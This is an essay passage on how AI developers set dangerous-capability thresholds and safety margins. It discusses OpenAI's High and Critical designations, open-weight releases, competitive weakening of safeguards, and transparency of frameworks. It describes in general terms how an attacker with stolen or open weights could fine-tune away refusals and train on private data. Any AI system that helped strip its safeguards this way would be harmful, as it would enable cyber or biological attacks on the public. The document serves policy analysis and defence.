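OpenAI has applied its precautionary rule to released products. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer, as High capability in biology (*ChatGPT agent System Card*). In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High capability in cybersecurity (*GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*).

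Private data was probably not a reason for either decision. In its governance framework, OpenAI explains its general practice by saying that it could not rule out that a model had reached a threshold, even without direct evidence. It attributes this uncertainty to progress in scaffolds and elicitation techniques. The biology threshold concerns novices, who seldom have private records. Customers also used both products through OpenAI's own services, and a state would be unlikely to want to upload its secrets there.

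These decisions still offered some protection against an attacker with private data. A model at the High level must have stronger safeguards before release and stronger security for its weights. Weight security matters more here because a state would need the weights to fine-tune the model in secret. OpenAI could get this benefit without estimating g, as long as it accepted that its measurement might be too low.

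The same precaution is much harder to apply to an open-weight model, since users can train away its refusals and the developer can't secure weights it has already published. If OpenAI had treated gpt-oss as High in biology, it could hardly have published the weights under its own policy. It released gpt-oss on the basis of its fine-tuning tests, only weeks after ChatGPT agent. A developer with a product to release therefore has the strongest incentive to trust its tests when the weights will be open, which is also when private data could make those tests most misleading.

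### After a model has crossed the line

In August 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI could not rule out that the then-unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, which is the level above High. Under OpenAI's 2025 policy, one way for a model to reach Critical is to find and develop working attacks on unreported flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. On 1 September, OpenAI named Astra its first model at that level in *Path to Astra*, and it began releasing the model two days later.

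A safety margin can support the claim that a model is too weak to be dangerous, but OpenAI can no longer make that claim about Astra. The score is already too high with OpenAI's own data, and better data could only raise it. OpenAI has to argue instead that attackers can't access the capability. It limited Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced requests.

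Private data still matters, because a state that stole Astra's weights could remove the refusals and also train the model on the state's own records. The result might be much more dangerous than the model OpenAI tested. OpenAI's framework has no cybersecurity level above Critical, so the added danger would not cross another threshold that requires more protection. OpenAI would have to consider that danger when deciding how well to guard the weights.

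In about seven months, OpenAI went from treating a model as High in cybersecurity to calling one Critical. When models improve this quickly, an alert threshold may give little warning. If one model scores 30% and its successor scores 55%, the successor passes both the alert threshold of 37% and the danger level of 50% at once. Testing more often during training can catch the rise between those scores, and the EU Code requires lighter tests at suitable points throughout a model's development.

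### The price of a wide margin

A developer that acts at 21% when danger begins at 50% will restrict many models that no attacker could make dangerous. These false alarms delay useful products, and refusals can hinder people who defend computer networks. Staff may also learn to ignore alerts. A false alarm does little harm if it leads to a week of extra testing, but a lot if it leads the developer to withhold a model's weights permanently.

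If safeguards cost C and would prevent a harm of H, they are worth having when the probability that an attacker can make the model dangerous is greater than C/H. With invented figures of $20 million for the safeguards and $1 billion for the harm, the break-even probability is 2%. A developer who thought there was a 10% chance that g exceeded the margin should then pay for the safeguards, even though nine out of ten such alarms would be false. This assumes that the safeguards work and that someone can put a price on the harm. Goemans and colleagues leave others to decide the acceptable level of risk, which also depends on the model's benefits.

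The calculation also supports a wider margin for open-weight releases. A developer can add safeguards to a closed model if new evidence of danger appears, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. A score low enough to justify selling access to a model might therefore be too high to justify publishing its weights.

A margin is hard to use when a test is almost too easy. If a model already solves 96% of the tasks, ten times the effective data would only reduce its failures from 4% to about 3% under the formula in the worked example, but the attacker might have gained a lot on harder work that the test doesn't include. Every strong model would also be above any sensible alert threshold, so the alert would not help distinguish between them. OpenAI recognises part of the problem when it notes that some tests can help rule out a capability, but that passing them does not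 prove a model has it.

Harder tests are the obvious fix, but they require more skilled people to write them, and the hardest realistic tasks may come from operations that states keep secret. A developer without such tests could apply the precautionary rule and treat the threshold as crossed. That is reasonable for one release, but a developer that does this at every release is no longer measuring the risk and needs to show that its safeguards are good enough for almost any model.

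Commercial pressure discourages wide safety margins. If rivals release similar models, a developer that waits can lose customers without making anyone safer. OpenAI allows itself to reduce its safeguards if another company releases a comparably dangerous model without them, provided that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, that it announces the change, and that its own protection remains stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind also considers what other public models can already do. This reasoning is fair for a single decision, but the common standard could fall if each company used the previous company's release to justify weakening its own safeguards.

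Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared 12 companies' policies with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They argue that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened commitments without a clear explanation. The scores cover written promises, not what companies do, and several policies have changed since, not always towards firmer commitments. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic would no longer pause for lack of adequate safeguards if it had no significant lead over a competitor.

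A company can easily shrink a margin that nobody outside it can see, and OpenAI did not share its biology thresholds even with METR. Vague promises are also hard to enforce, because a company that has promised only an "appropriate" margin could defend almost any number. California's law on frontier AI allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own published framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation.

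Developers have reasons to keep some of this private, since detailed test results might show an attacker which model to steal or where it needs more training. But a developer could publish the size of its margin, and how much of it allows for attackers' better data, without revealing any test tasks. Outsiders could then challenge the margin, and would notice if it shrank in the next version of the policy.
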